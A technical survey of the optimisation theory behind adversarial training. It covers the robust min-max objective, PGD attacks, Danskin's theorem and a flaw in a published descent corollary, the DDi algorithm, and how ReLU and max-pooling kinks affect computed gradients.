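# Convergence of adversarial training: non-concave inner maximisation, ReLU and max-pooling, and what can be proved

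## What does adversarial training ask an optimiser to do?

Adversarial training is a way of training neural networks so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's answer. To train an ordinary image classifier, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss on labelled pictures. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. Networks trained this way can be very accurate and still be fooled by small, deliberate changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of unseen digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack altered them.

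At every step of adversarial training, a search procedure looks for the most damaging small change to each picture, and the network then learns from the altered picture. This works well enough to have become a standard defence against such changes. Its success does not establish whether the procedure converges, or to what, and the usual theory of neural network training makes assumptions that are false here.

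### The objective

For a training example with input x and label y, the attacker may add to x any δ from a *perturbation set* S, usually all δ whose norm is at most a radius ε. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry of δ, so each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, they set ε = 0.3. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

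Write g(θ,δ) for the loss on x + δ when the network has weights θ. Finding the allowed δ that makes g largest, with the weights held fixed, is the *inner maximisation*, and any δ that attains the maximum is a *maximiser*. The value of that maximum, as a function of the weights, is the *robust loss* φ. Training then aims at

min over θ of φ(θ), where φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ,δ).

With many examples, the objective is the average of such maxima, and each example gets its own perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) moves the maximum outside the average, which gives the same objective because the perturbation of one picture does not affect the loss of another. Mądry and colleagues trace the general form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decisions that minimise the worst possible loss.

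This objective is attractive because it does not depend on any particular attack. If φ(θ) is small, no allowed perturbation can produce a large loss, including those nobody has thought to look for. But computing φ(θ) is usually infeasible for a large network. An attack finds one δ, and the loss at that δ is only a lower bound on the maximum.

### One training step

A step begins with the attack. The optimiser draws a batch of examples at random, holds the weights still and searches for a damaging δ for each example. The cheapest search in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the loss responds to each pixel and then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

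δ = ε · sign(∇_δ g(θ,0)).

If the loss were linear in δ, this would be an exact maximiser, because each pixel would contribute separately and do the most harm at one end of its range. Over a distance of ε a real network can be far from linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + α · sign(∇_δ g(θ,δₖ))).

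Here Π is projection, which returns the nearest point of the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each entry to the interval [−ε, ε]. The method is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because climbing g is the same as descending −g. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point of the perturbation set and took 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR10.

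Then comes the update. Call the perturbation that the attack found δ̂. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed input, averages it over the batch, and moves the weights a distance governed by the step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇_θ g(θₜ,δ̂).

This calculation treats δ̂ as a constant, even though the δ̂ that the attack finds depends on the weights. The network therefore takes an ordinary training step on altered pictures. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima, justifies ignoring this dependence when its conditions hold.

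After the update, the attack starts afresh on the next batch. The main drawback is computing time. A 7-step attack takes seven gradient computations before the one that changes the weights, so each weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. That is a strong reason to stop the attack early, and Liang and colleagues observe that practitioners generally do so instead of seeking the true maximum.

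### What the theory of SGD guarantees

Without the attack, the procedure would be plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), for which there is a clean theorem. Let f be the function to minimise. The theorem needs f to be *smooth*, in the technical sense that its gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved:

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for some constant L.

At any point where the gradient is nonzero, its negative is a *descent direction*, meaning that every sufficiently small step along it lowers f. Weissmann (2026) proves this in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* for any continuously differentiable function. What smoothness adds is a measure of "sufficiently small". Without it, as Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) put it in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, the gradient would be a poor guide to how far to move. With it, f lies below a parabola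 that touches it at the current point:

f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

SGD moves by −ηvₜ, where vₜ is an estimate of the gradient from a random batch. Suppose that vₜ is unbiased, so that its average over all possible batches is exactly ∇f(θₜ), and that its variance is at most σ². Put the step into the parabola bound, average over the batch, and keep η at or below 1/L. The result is the one-step descent inequality:

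E[f(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ f(θₜ) − (η/2)‖∇f(θₜ)‖² + (L/2)η²σ².

The middle term is progress and the last term is damage from noise. Now add up the inequality over T steps. The intermediate values of f cancel, and since f never drops below its lowest value f*, the total progress cannot exceed f(θ₀) − f* plus the accumulated noise. Rearranged, in the form that *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives, this is

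average over t of E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2(f(θ₀) − f*)/(ηT) + Lησ².

A small η makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Choosing η in proportion to 1/√T balances them, and the bound then falls like 1/√T. Ghadimi and Lan (2013) established this kind of result in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. To their knowledge, no earlier analysis of SGD could handle non-convex functions. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) has a version with explicit constants for a fixed step size.

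The theorem guarantees only that, at some step during the run, the weights come close to a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. That point need not be a good minimum. Convergence is also slow, since halving the bound on the gradient's size takes sixteen times as many steps. But the theorem covers any smooth function, however non-convex, and researchers in adversarial training would be glad to have the same guarantee for φ.

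### Which assumptions fail

The proof used four facts about f and vₜ, and two of them cause no special difficulty when φ replaces f. The function φ has a lower bound because the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is never negative. The noise must have bounded variance, but ordinary training needs that assumption just as much. The other two facts, that f is smooth and that vₜ is an unbiased gradient *of that same f*, fail in three ways.

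| What goes wrong | Assumption it breaks | Would a perfect attack cure it? | Would a network without kinks cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several perturbations tie for worst, and φ has a kink there | φ is smooth | No | No |
| The attack stops short of the maximum | The gradient is an unbiased gradient of φ | Yes | No |
| ReLU and max-pooling units put kinks in g itself | φ is smooth | No | Yes |

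Ties are the least obvious of these. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu et al., 2020) illustrates them with a one-weight example. Let the input be 1 and the loss be g(θ,δ) = log(1 + exp(θ(1 + δ))), which is smooth, with δ between −ε and ε and ε less than 1. The attacker's best choice is δ = ε when θ is positive and δ = −ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0 the input has no influence on the loss, so every δ ties. The slope of the worst-case loss φ therefore approaches (1 − ε)/2 from the left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 from the right. It jumps by ε, which is larger for a stronger attacker, so the slope is not Lipschitz for any constant L.

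*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves more generally that the robust loss stays Lipschitz in the weights, so its value cannot change arbitrarily fast, but that the bound on how fast its gradient changes is lost even when the plain loss is smooth. Even if g is concave in δ, so that gradient ascent can find the maximum, φ need not be smooth, a difficulty that Zhang, Xu and So (2026) stress in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*.

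Sampling noise averages out over batches, but an attack that stops short of the maximum supplies the gradient of some function other than φ, and averaging over more batches does not correct this. Liang and colleagues give an extreme example with one weight θ, where the robust loss φ is the maximum of max(θδ,0)² over δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the true maximiser is δ = 1 and φ has slope 2. The input gradient is zero at δ = 0, so a gradient attack that starts there never leaves. The gradient with respect to the weight is also zero there, so training halts with a robust loss of 1, although the minimum is 0.

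Most attacks do far better than that, and the theorem allows some error. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal show that the proof only needs the average step to have a sufficiently positive inner product with the true gradient, so exact unbiasedness is not required. An error of fixed size is then harmless while the gradient is large, but it can outweigh the gradient near a stationary point, where the gradient is small. Eliminating the error would require solving the inner problem globally. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) notes that this is hard whenever g is not concave in δ, and gives adversarial training as its first example.

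The third problem comes from the network's ReLU and max-pooling units. A ReLU unit outputs max(z,0), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values and has a kink wherever two of them tie for largest. Both put kinks in g as a function of the weights, even with δ fixed, and as a function of the perturbation, so they affect the attack as well as the weight update. Ordinary training of such networks breaks the smoothness assumption in the same way, but the other two problems are specific to adversarial training.

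### Why "saddle point" is a loose name

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, and Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, use the term as a synonym for min-max optimisation. Strictly, a saddle point is an equilibrium, a pair (θ*,δ*) at which the attacker cannot raise the loss by changing δ alone and the trainer cannot lower it by changing θ alone. Adversarial training instead seeks weights that minimise φ, and the order of play matters because the attacker responds anew to every choice of weights.

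The robust loss can have a minimum even when the game between trainer and attacker has no saddle point. Let g(θ,δ) = (θ − δ)² with δ between −1 and 1. The attacker's best reply is the end of the interval farther from θ, so the robust loss is φ(θ) = (|θ| + 1)², which has its minimum at θ = 0, where φ = 1. But the game has no saddle point, at θ = 0 or anywhere else. Against δ = 1, for example, the trainer would move to θ = 1, where the loss is zero, and the attacker would then switch to δ = −1. The minimum is also at a kink in φ, the only point where the attacker's two best replies tie. Ties therefore cannot be dismissed as rare accidents on the way to a solution, since they may occur at the solution itself.

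The same distinction applies to convergence theorems, which may bound the distance from stationarity either for φ or for the two-player game. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate criteria, each with its own computational complexity. Their theory assumes that g is smooth and concave in δ, and they state that it does not cover their own MNIST test, which is non-smooth.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in 2017. They used Danskin's theorem to argue that the gradient at the perturbed input is the right one to follow, but conceded that "the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem do not hold for our problem", because ReLU and max-pooling introduce kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. (Ties are an obstacle to the SGD theorem but not to Danskin's.) They defended the method with experiments in which PGD runs from different starting points reached similar losses and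 the loss on perturbed inputs fell steadily throughout training. This left open why the method should work when Danskin's theorem does not apply, and whether another theorem could replace it.

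## Is the gradient at the worst-case input a descent direction?

Each weight update follows the gradient at one perturbed input, but the robust loss φ is a maximum over all allowed perturbed inputs. Suppose for now that the attack is perfect and that g is smooth in the weights. The only remaining difficulty is ties between maximisers. Mądry and colleagues argued in an appendix that even with ties, a small step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ. Their proof contains a sign error, and the claim is false.

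### Danskin's theorem

At a kink φ has no gradient, but it can still have a slope in each direction. The *directional derivative* of φ along h is

φ′(θ;h) = lim (φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t as t falls to 0 through positive values.

If the slope along h is negative, h is a descent direction. For a differentiable function, the slope along −h is minus the slope along h. This can fail at a kink. For example, |θ| rises at rate 1 in both directions from zero.

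Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives these slopes for a function defined as a maximum. It assumes that the perturbation set S is compact (closed and bounded, as a norm ball is), that g is continuous and has a gradient in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together. Let S*(θ) be the set of maximisers at θ. Then φ is locally Lipschitz, it has a directional derivative along every h, and

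φ′(θ;h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h·∇_θ g(θ,δ).

Nothing here requires g to be concave in δ or convex in θ. But the formula involves exact maximisers, and all of them.

The proof bounds the rise in φ from below and above. For the lower bound, if δ is a maximiser at θ, then φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th,δ), which equals φ(θ) + t h·∇_θ g(θ,δ) up to terms much smaller than t. So φ rises at least as fast as the loss at each maximiser. The upper bound uses a maximiser δₜ at the shifted weights θ + th. Because g(θ,δₜ) ≤ φ(θ), the rise in φ is no larger than the rise in g at δₜ. By compactness, δₜ converges along some sequence of t tending to zero. Its limit is a maximiser at θ, and because the gradient is continuous, the slope of g at δₜ converges to the slope at that limit.

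The formula means that the worst-case loss has a negative slope in a direction only if moving the weights that way lowers the loss at every maximiser, because after the weights move, the attacker can use whichever of the tied perturbations now does the most harm.

When there is only one maximiser δ*, the maximum has one term and φ has an ordinary gradient, ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ,δ*). Papers on adversarial training sometimes present this special case as the whole theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, states it without requiring a unique maximiser, and gives the inexact attack as the reason the theorem does not strictly apply.

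### The error in Corollary A.2

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem correctly and then draw from it their Corollary A.2. Let δ̄ be any maximiser. If the gradient ∇_θ g(θ,δ̄) is nonzero, the corollary says, its negative is a descent direction for φ. The proof puts h = ∇_θ g(θ,δ̄) into Danskin's formula. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers,

φ′(θ;h) ≥ h·h = ‖h‖² > 0.

That is correct, and it shows that φ *rises* along h. The proof then concludes that φ falls along −h, which would follow if φ were differentiable. At a tie, the formula gives something else:

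φ′(θ;−h) = − min over δ in S*(θ) of h·∇_θ g(θ,δ) ≥ −‖h‖².

The bound limits how fast φ can fall but does not show that φ falls. Showing that requires h to have a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser, and the proof establishes this only for δ̄.

The same reasoning applies to the smallest loss over a set of allowed inputs, which *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) considers. Danskin's formula then has a minimum in place of the maximum, so the slope along −h is at most −‖h‖² and a single gradient gives a descent direction. A single gradient is therefore enough when the input and the weights are both chosen to lower the same loss, but not when an opponent chooses the input.

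A one-weight example from the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) refutes the corollary. The example uses g(θ,δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. For δ = 1 the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a step of size η against it moves θ to −η and raises φ from 0 to η.

The corollary's failure at θ = 0 arguably matters little, since θ = 0 minimises |θ| and no step could have lowered φ. But the corollary can also fail at a point where φ can still decrease.

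### A step that raises the loss at any step size

Take two weights, θ = (θ₁,θ₂), and let

g(θ,δ) = θ₂ + θ₁(ReLU(δ) − 2ReLU(−δ)), with δ between −1 and 1.

The expression in brackets equals δ when δ is positive and 2δ when δ is negative, so it covers every value from −2 to 1. The ReLU units act only on the perturbation. In the weights g is linear, and all of Danskin's assumptions hold. The attacker's best choice is δ = 1 when θ₁ is positive and δ = −1 when θ₁ is negative, which gives

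φ(θ) = θ₂ + max(θ₁, −2θ₁).

At θ = (0,1) every perturbation δ gives the same loss, so φ = 1. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient there is (1,1), and a descent step of size η leads to (−η, 1 − η), where the worst perturbation is δ = −1. The decrease in θ₂ lowers the loss by η, but moving θ₁ away from zero raises it by 2η, so φ = 1 − η + 2η = 1 + η. The loss rises however small η is, so a smaller step size does not help.

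If the attack returns δ = −1 instead, the gradient is (−2,1) and the step again ends at 1 + η. Among the tied perturbations, only those with |δ| < 1/2 have a gradient whose negative lowers φ. The attack cannot distinguish them from the others by their loss, which is the same everywhere.

A descent direction does exist. The convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers, meaning the set of all their weighted averages, is the line segment from (−2,1) to (1,1). Its shortest vector is (0,1), and a step against that vector leads to (0, 1 − η) and lowers φ to 1 − η.

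In general, let v be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers. If v is nonzero, −v is a descent direction, and no direction of the same length is steeper. Every vector u in the hull satisfies v·u ≥ ‖v‖², because otherwise a small move from v towards u would produce a shorter vector. By Danskin's formula, the slope of φ along −v is therefore at most −‖v‖². If v is zero, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the slope is at least zero in every direction and θ is a stationary point.

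Under Danskin's assumptions, the hull is exactly the *Clarke subdifferential* of φ, the standard substitute for the gradient at a kink. Liang and colleagues cite a version of the theorem for losses that also have kinks in the weights, and stress that a method needs at least one exact maximiser to obtain an element of this set. The gradient at an exact maximiser is therefore a subgradient. The mistake in the corollary is to assume that the negative of any subgradient is a descent direction for φ.

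### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the claim that the gradient at a worst-case input always gives a descent direction. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, they gave a counterexample in which a step against the gradient at an optimal perturbation can raise the robust loss, whatever the step size. They also proposed an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that looks for the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at optimal perturbations.

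*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) writes out the DDi algorithm and adapts it to text. For each batch, DDi runs the attack M times from different starting points, producing M perturbed copies of the batch, and computes the average weight gradient on each copy. It then looks for M non-negative coefficients, summing to one, that make the weighted average of these gradients as short as possible. This problem has only M unknowns, however large the network. Finally, DDi divides the resulting vector by its length and steps in the opposite direction.

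In the two-weight example, two perturbations are enough, because weighting the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 by 2/3 and 1/3 gives an average of (0,1). In a real network, M attacks may miss some maximisers, and the computed direction accounts only for the perturbations they found. If each of K pictures in a batch had M tied perturbations, there would be M^K ways to combine them, of which DDi uses M. The attacks and weight gradients together take about M times as much computation as in ordinary PGD training.

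Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gave better directions than PGD on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR10. In the CIFAR10 runs, robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable. Those early gains were for networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a unit's values by their mean and spread over the batch. PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, the more usual design, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

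ReLU and batch normalisation both fall outside Danskin's theorem as DDi uses it. ReLU puts kinks in the loss as a function of the weights, which is a separate difficulty. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one picture depend on how the attack changed the others, so the maximum no longer splits into one problem per picture. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show an ablation that adds both features back, together with momentum. Momentum mixes earlier gradients into each step and so changes the direction that DDi computed. Cevher co-authored the DDi paper, but he says in his lecture course that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

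Experiments by Raina and colleagues are another reason for caution. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it by replacing words. Under one such attack, the model trained in the ordinary way kept 20.4% accuracy, and the DDi model kept 61.1%. Most of this apparent gain arose because DDi had made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which left the attack with little signal to follow. When the attacker rescaled the model's confidence, which does not change its answers, the DDi model's accuracy under attack fell to 23.1%.

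The division by the gradient's length at the end of DDi was the cause, not the combination of gradients. The same division in ordinary training, with no attack, raised apparent accuracy to 53.0%. Extra perturbations did not help once the attacker had corrected for confidence. With five attack steps for each perturbation, increasing M from 3 to 5 changed accuracy from 31.1% to 28.1%, a difference within the spread between runs. With M fixed at 3, increasing the attack steps from three to seven raised accuracy from 23.1% to 31.2%. In these tests, a stronger attack helped more than a larger set of tied perturbations. The result does not settle what happened on CIFAR10, because these tests used text rather than images, and the attacks during training changed the model's internal word representations rather than the words themselves.

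### How often does the error matter?

Most weights are not at a tie, and where φ has a gradient, any maximiser supplies it. The proof takes two lines. Let δ* be a maximiser at θ, and consider the difference φ(θ′) − g(θ′,δ*) as a function of θ′. It is never negative and equals zero at θ′ = θ, so it has a minimum there. If both functions are differentiable at θ, the gradient of the difference is zero, and

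∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ,δ*).

Economists call this an envelope theorem. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) builds on a 2002 result by Milgrom and Segal to prove a version for generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The theorem does not require a unique maximiser. If several perturbations tie for the maximum at a point where φ is differentiable, they all have the same weight gradient, so any of them gives the gradient of φ.

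Since φ is locally Lipschitz, it is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, by Rademacher's theorem. Corollary A.2 can fail only on that set. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fall in it with probability zero. Mądry and colleagues argued similarly that training will never encounter the problematic points at the kinks that ReLU and max-pooling cause.

This defence is weaker than it looks for ties, because minimisation can drive the weights towards them. The gradient at the worst perturbation must be zero at a minimum without a kink, but at a kink the tied perturbations can have nonzero gradients that balance each other, as the slopes of |θ| do at zero. This can easily happen where a weight is exactly zero. Suppose the network multiplies a pixel by a weight w and uses the pixel in no other way. At w = 0, the attacker can change the pixel without affecting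 the loss, so all those changes tie. But the derivative with respect to w is proportional to the pixel's value, which the attacker controls, so φ typically has a kink there.

The first layer of the robust MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such kinks would favour this kind of solution, but Mądry and colleagues did not test whether the zero weights were minima at a kink.

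A gradient step can also raise the loss when it starts near a tie. For φ = |θ| and a step of size η, the loss rises from every starting point within η/2 of zero, except zero itself if the attack happens to return δ = 0 there. In the two-weight example, it rises whenever θ₁ is nonzero and lies between −η/3 and η/3. Away from the tie, φ is differentiable at these points and the gradient is correct, but the step is long enough to cross the kink. A short enough step would lower φ. However, the safe step size shrinks to zero as the weights approach the tie, whereas a smooth function has one step size that is safe everywhere. This is why the one-step descent inequality behind the SGD theorem has no counterpart here.

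A rise at one step can still be part of steady progress. Continue the two-weight example from θ = (0,1), with an attack that returns δ = 1 whenever there is a tie:

| Step | Weights, using one maximiser | φ | Weights, using the shortest vector | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (−η, 1 − η) | 1 + η | (0, 1 − η) | 1 − η |
| 2 | (η, 1 − 2η) | 1 − η | (0, 1 − 2η) | 1 − 2η |
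| 3 | (0, 1 − 3η) | 1 − 3η | (0, 1 − 3η) | 1 − 3η |

After the bad first step, δ = −1 is the only maximiser, and its gradient pushes θ₁ back across the kink. By the third step the two methods have reached the same weights, and the cycle then repeats. Averaging over tied perturbations within each step gained nothing over using them in successive steps. Subgradient methods can converge in this way without descent at every step. The example also suggests one reason PGD training might lose little by ignoring the correction, though a two-weight example cannot show that this happens in a network.

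### Ties and near-ties

Experiments with real networks cannot easily confirm an exact tie. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The perturbations it found had similar losses, but they were about as far apart as random points of the perturbation set and nearly at right angles to each other. The loss was clearly lower halfway between two of them, so they were separate peaks. Cevher's seminar slides show similar measurements under a heading that describes optimised perturbations as "typically not unique".

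Strictly, these are near-ties. If the highest peak exceeds the next by any amount at all, the maximiser is unique, Danskin's theorem supplies a true gradient, and a sufficiently small step lowers φ. The gap matters because it limits the step. Let h be the weight gradient at the worst perturbation, u the gradient at the runner-up, and γ the difference between their losses. A step of size η against h changes the runner-up's loss by about −η h·u. If h·u is negative, that loss rises, and φ ends higher than it began once

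η |h·u| > γ.

In the two-weight example with θ₁ slightly positive, γ = 3θ₁ and h·u = −1, which gives the threshold of η/3 found above.

Two peaks of nearly equal height therefore cause harm only if their *weight* gradients also point against each other, so that lowering one raises the other. The restart experiments measured distances and angles between perturbations in the space of pictures, but two very different perturbations of a picture might still have similar weight gradients. Averaging over a batch can also hide the effect, since a rise in φ for one picture may be smaller than the falls for the rest. Finding out how often near-ties spoil a step would require measuring h·u and γ along a training run and comparing them with the step size.

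A weaker statement by Mądry and colleagues does hold regardless of ties. For a differentiable g, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack found. They offered this as a defence of PGD, which may stop at a local maximum, but it guarantees that each step makes progress against only that one perturbation.

### Assuming that the maximiser is unique

Assuming that every θ has exactly one maximiser rules out ties. Under Danskin's other assumptions, φ then has a continuous gradient everywhere, and Corollary A.2 becomes true. But the SGD theorem also needs φ to be smooth, which is a stronger condition. Let g(θ,δ) = θδ − δ⁴/4, with both variables between −1 and 1. This function is concave in δ, and its only maximiser is δ = θ^(1/3). The robust loss is φ(θ) = (3/4)|θ|^(4/3), which is differentiable but not smooth, because its slope θ^(1/3) changes infinitely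 fast at zero.

*Strong concavity* closes this gap. Suppose g curves downward in δ everywhere by at least a fixed μ > 0, S is convex, and the gradients of g change at a rate of at most L. The maximiser then moves at most L/μ times as far as the weights do. The gradient of φ changes both directly with the weights and through the maximiser, so its Lipschitz constant is at most L + L²/μ. With an exact attack, the SGD theorem then applies to φ as it does to an ordinary loss. As μ approaches zero, the constant grows without limit, so the theorem permits only very small steps.

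Trained networks do not satisfy this condition. A strongly concave function has a single peak, but Mądry and colleagues found many peaks with dips between them. Uniqueness of the maximiser is harder to rule out, because two peaks can be nearly equal in height and still leave only one maximiser. The descent argument also works without uniqueness if all maximisers at a given θ have the same weight gradient. Unlike strong concavity, the concavity that Zhang, Xu and So assume in their 2026 paper allows ties, as in the example g = θδ.

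## What do ReLU and max-pooling break, and does it matter?

Mądry and colleagues set aside the kinks of ReLU and max-pooling units, arguing that they have measure zero and so training should never encounter them. This is nearly right for the gradients that software computes. But the SGD theorem also depends on how much the gradient changes between one step and the next, and the kinks having measure zero does not limit that change.

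### Where the kinks are

A ReLU unit computes max(z, 0), where z = w·x + b is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. At the kink, z = 0, the Clarke subdifferential is the interval [0,1], but a program has to return one number as the derivative. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) note in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all return 0.

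A max-pooling unit outputs the largest value in a small window, often two by two, so its slope is 1 with respect to that value and 0 with respect to the others. If several values tie for largest, the Clarke subdifferential contains every way of dividing a total slope of 1 among them. Libraries assign all of it to the first tied entry, so four equal values produce (1,0,0,0). *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) compares this with an equal split, (¼,¼,¼,¼), which is the shortest vector in the subdifferential.

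Whether a unit is at its kink depends on both the weights and the image. Its output can have a kink with respect to the weights, which affects the network's update, or with respect to the input, which affects the attack. The flat black background of an MNIST digit can produce the second kind without the first. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so its outputs are equal wherever the surrounding pixels are equal. The max-pooling unit above it then has a tie whatever the weights are. The tied values are the same function of the weights, so the tie creates no kink with respect to the weights. It does create one with respect to the input, because changing a single pixel breaks the tie.

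The software's convention can make an attack fail at a tie. Suppose the loss is −max(x₁,x₂), so the attacker wants to lower the larger of two pixels, and the two start out equal. The library's gradient is (−1,0), so FGSM lowers x₁ by ε and leaves x₂ alone, and neither the maximum nor the loss changes. With the equal split, the gradient would be (−½,−½), FGSM would lower both pixels, and the loss would rise by ε. PGD recovers on its second step, which lowers x₂ because it is now the larger pixel. The random starting point that Mądry and colleagues used also breaks such ties. Still, the measure-zero argument does not cover this case, because pictures with flat regions are common and do not come from a continuous distribution.

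### Is the computed gradient correct?

The ordinary chain rule gives the right gradient at almost every choice of weights. Part of the reason is that, for a given picture, the weights at which a unit switches usually form a thin surface in weight space, which a random point almost surely misses. This argument is incomplete because, as Bolte and Pauwels (2019) point out in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, an inner layer can hold a later unit exactly at its kink over a whole region of weight space.

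They demonstrated this by drawing random weights for ReLU networks without biases. For some widths and depths, a unit had to evaluate ReLU(0) with clearly nonzero probability. If a layer receives a nonzero input, each of its units outputs zero with probability 1/2, so a layer of p units outputs only zeros with probability 2⁻ᵖ, and every unit in the next layer then evaluates ReLU(0). With two units per layer and ten layers, the probability that some unit evaluates ReLU(0) is 1 − (3/4)⁹, or about 92%. With ten units per layer, it is below 1%. The computed gradient is still correct in these cases, because the layer that outputs only zeros passes back a zero gradient and the network's output is constant nearby.

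A one-variable formula shows how the computation can go wrong. For every x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

and the slope is 1 everywhere. Backpropagation, the algorithm that libraries use to compute gradients, differentiates each piece and combines the results by the chain rule. At x = 0 it computes ReLU′(0) + ReLU′(0) = 0 + 0 = 0. If a program wrote x in this way inside the loss (x − 1)² and started training at exactly x = 0, the computed gradient would be zero and x would never move, although the minimum is at x = 1.

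The function x has no kink, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero contains only 1. The computed value, 0, is therefore not a subgradient of any standard kind. Boustany gives a variant with a kink, 2ReLU(x) − ⅓ReLU(−x), whose slope is ⅓ to the left of zero and 2 to the right. At zero, backpropagation again returns 0, which lies outside the Clarke interval [⅓,2].

Bolte and Pauwels repaired the theory by defining a weaker kind of derivative that includes such values. A *conservative field* for a function f assigns a set of vectors D(x) to each point x, subject to some technical conditions on the sets. The main requirement is that along every path x(t) of a suitably regular kind, at almost every time t,

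d/dt f(x(t)) = v·x′(t) for every v in D(x(t)).

For f(x) = x, take D(x) = {1} away from zero and D(0) = {0,1}. If a path crosses zero at nonzero speed, it is at zero only at isolated moments, when the equation need not hold. If it rests at zero, its velocity is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero. D can therefore include the wrong value 0 at x = 0, but a wrong value on a whole interval would violate the equation.

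Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere. They also prove that combining conservative fields for the pieces of a formula by the chain rule gives a conservative field for the whole. The same is not true of the Clarke subdifferential, as the example shows. Backpropagation combines the pieces by the chain rule, so its output always belongs to a conservative field. For networks made of the usual components, this output equals the true gradient except on finitely many smooth surfaces of lower dimension.

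This justifies using the computed gradient at almost every choice of weights, although it requires a weaker notion of stationarity. Every local minimum of f is still stationary in this weaker sense, but artefacts such as x = 0 in the example above may be too.

### Do computers land on kinks?

Bertoin and colleagues state a theorem that makes the "never encounter" part of the argument precise for ordinary training. If the initial weights are drawn at random from a box, and a factor that scales all the step sizes is drawn at random from an interval, then with probability one the value chosen for ReLU′(0) does not affect any step of the run.

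The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In one experiment, two small networks trained on MNIST with the same initial weights and the same batches, but one used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other used ReLU′(0) = 1. Their weights agreed exactly until step 65, when a unit received an input of exactly zero, and then diverged abruptly. Before then, the smallest input to any first-layer unit had been between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ in size, about the rounding error of the usual 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the two runs stayed identical.

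Bertoin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and checked whether the convention changed the gradient on any batch. Boustany did the same for max-pooling in VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10.

| Precision | ReLU: weights affected | ReLU: batches affected | Max-pooling: weights affected | Max-pooling: batches affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
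| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 100% | 47% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

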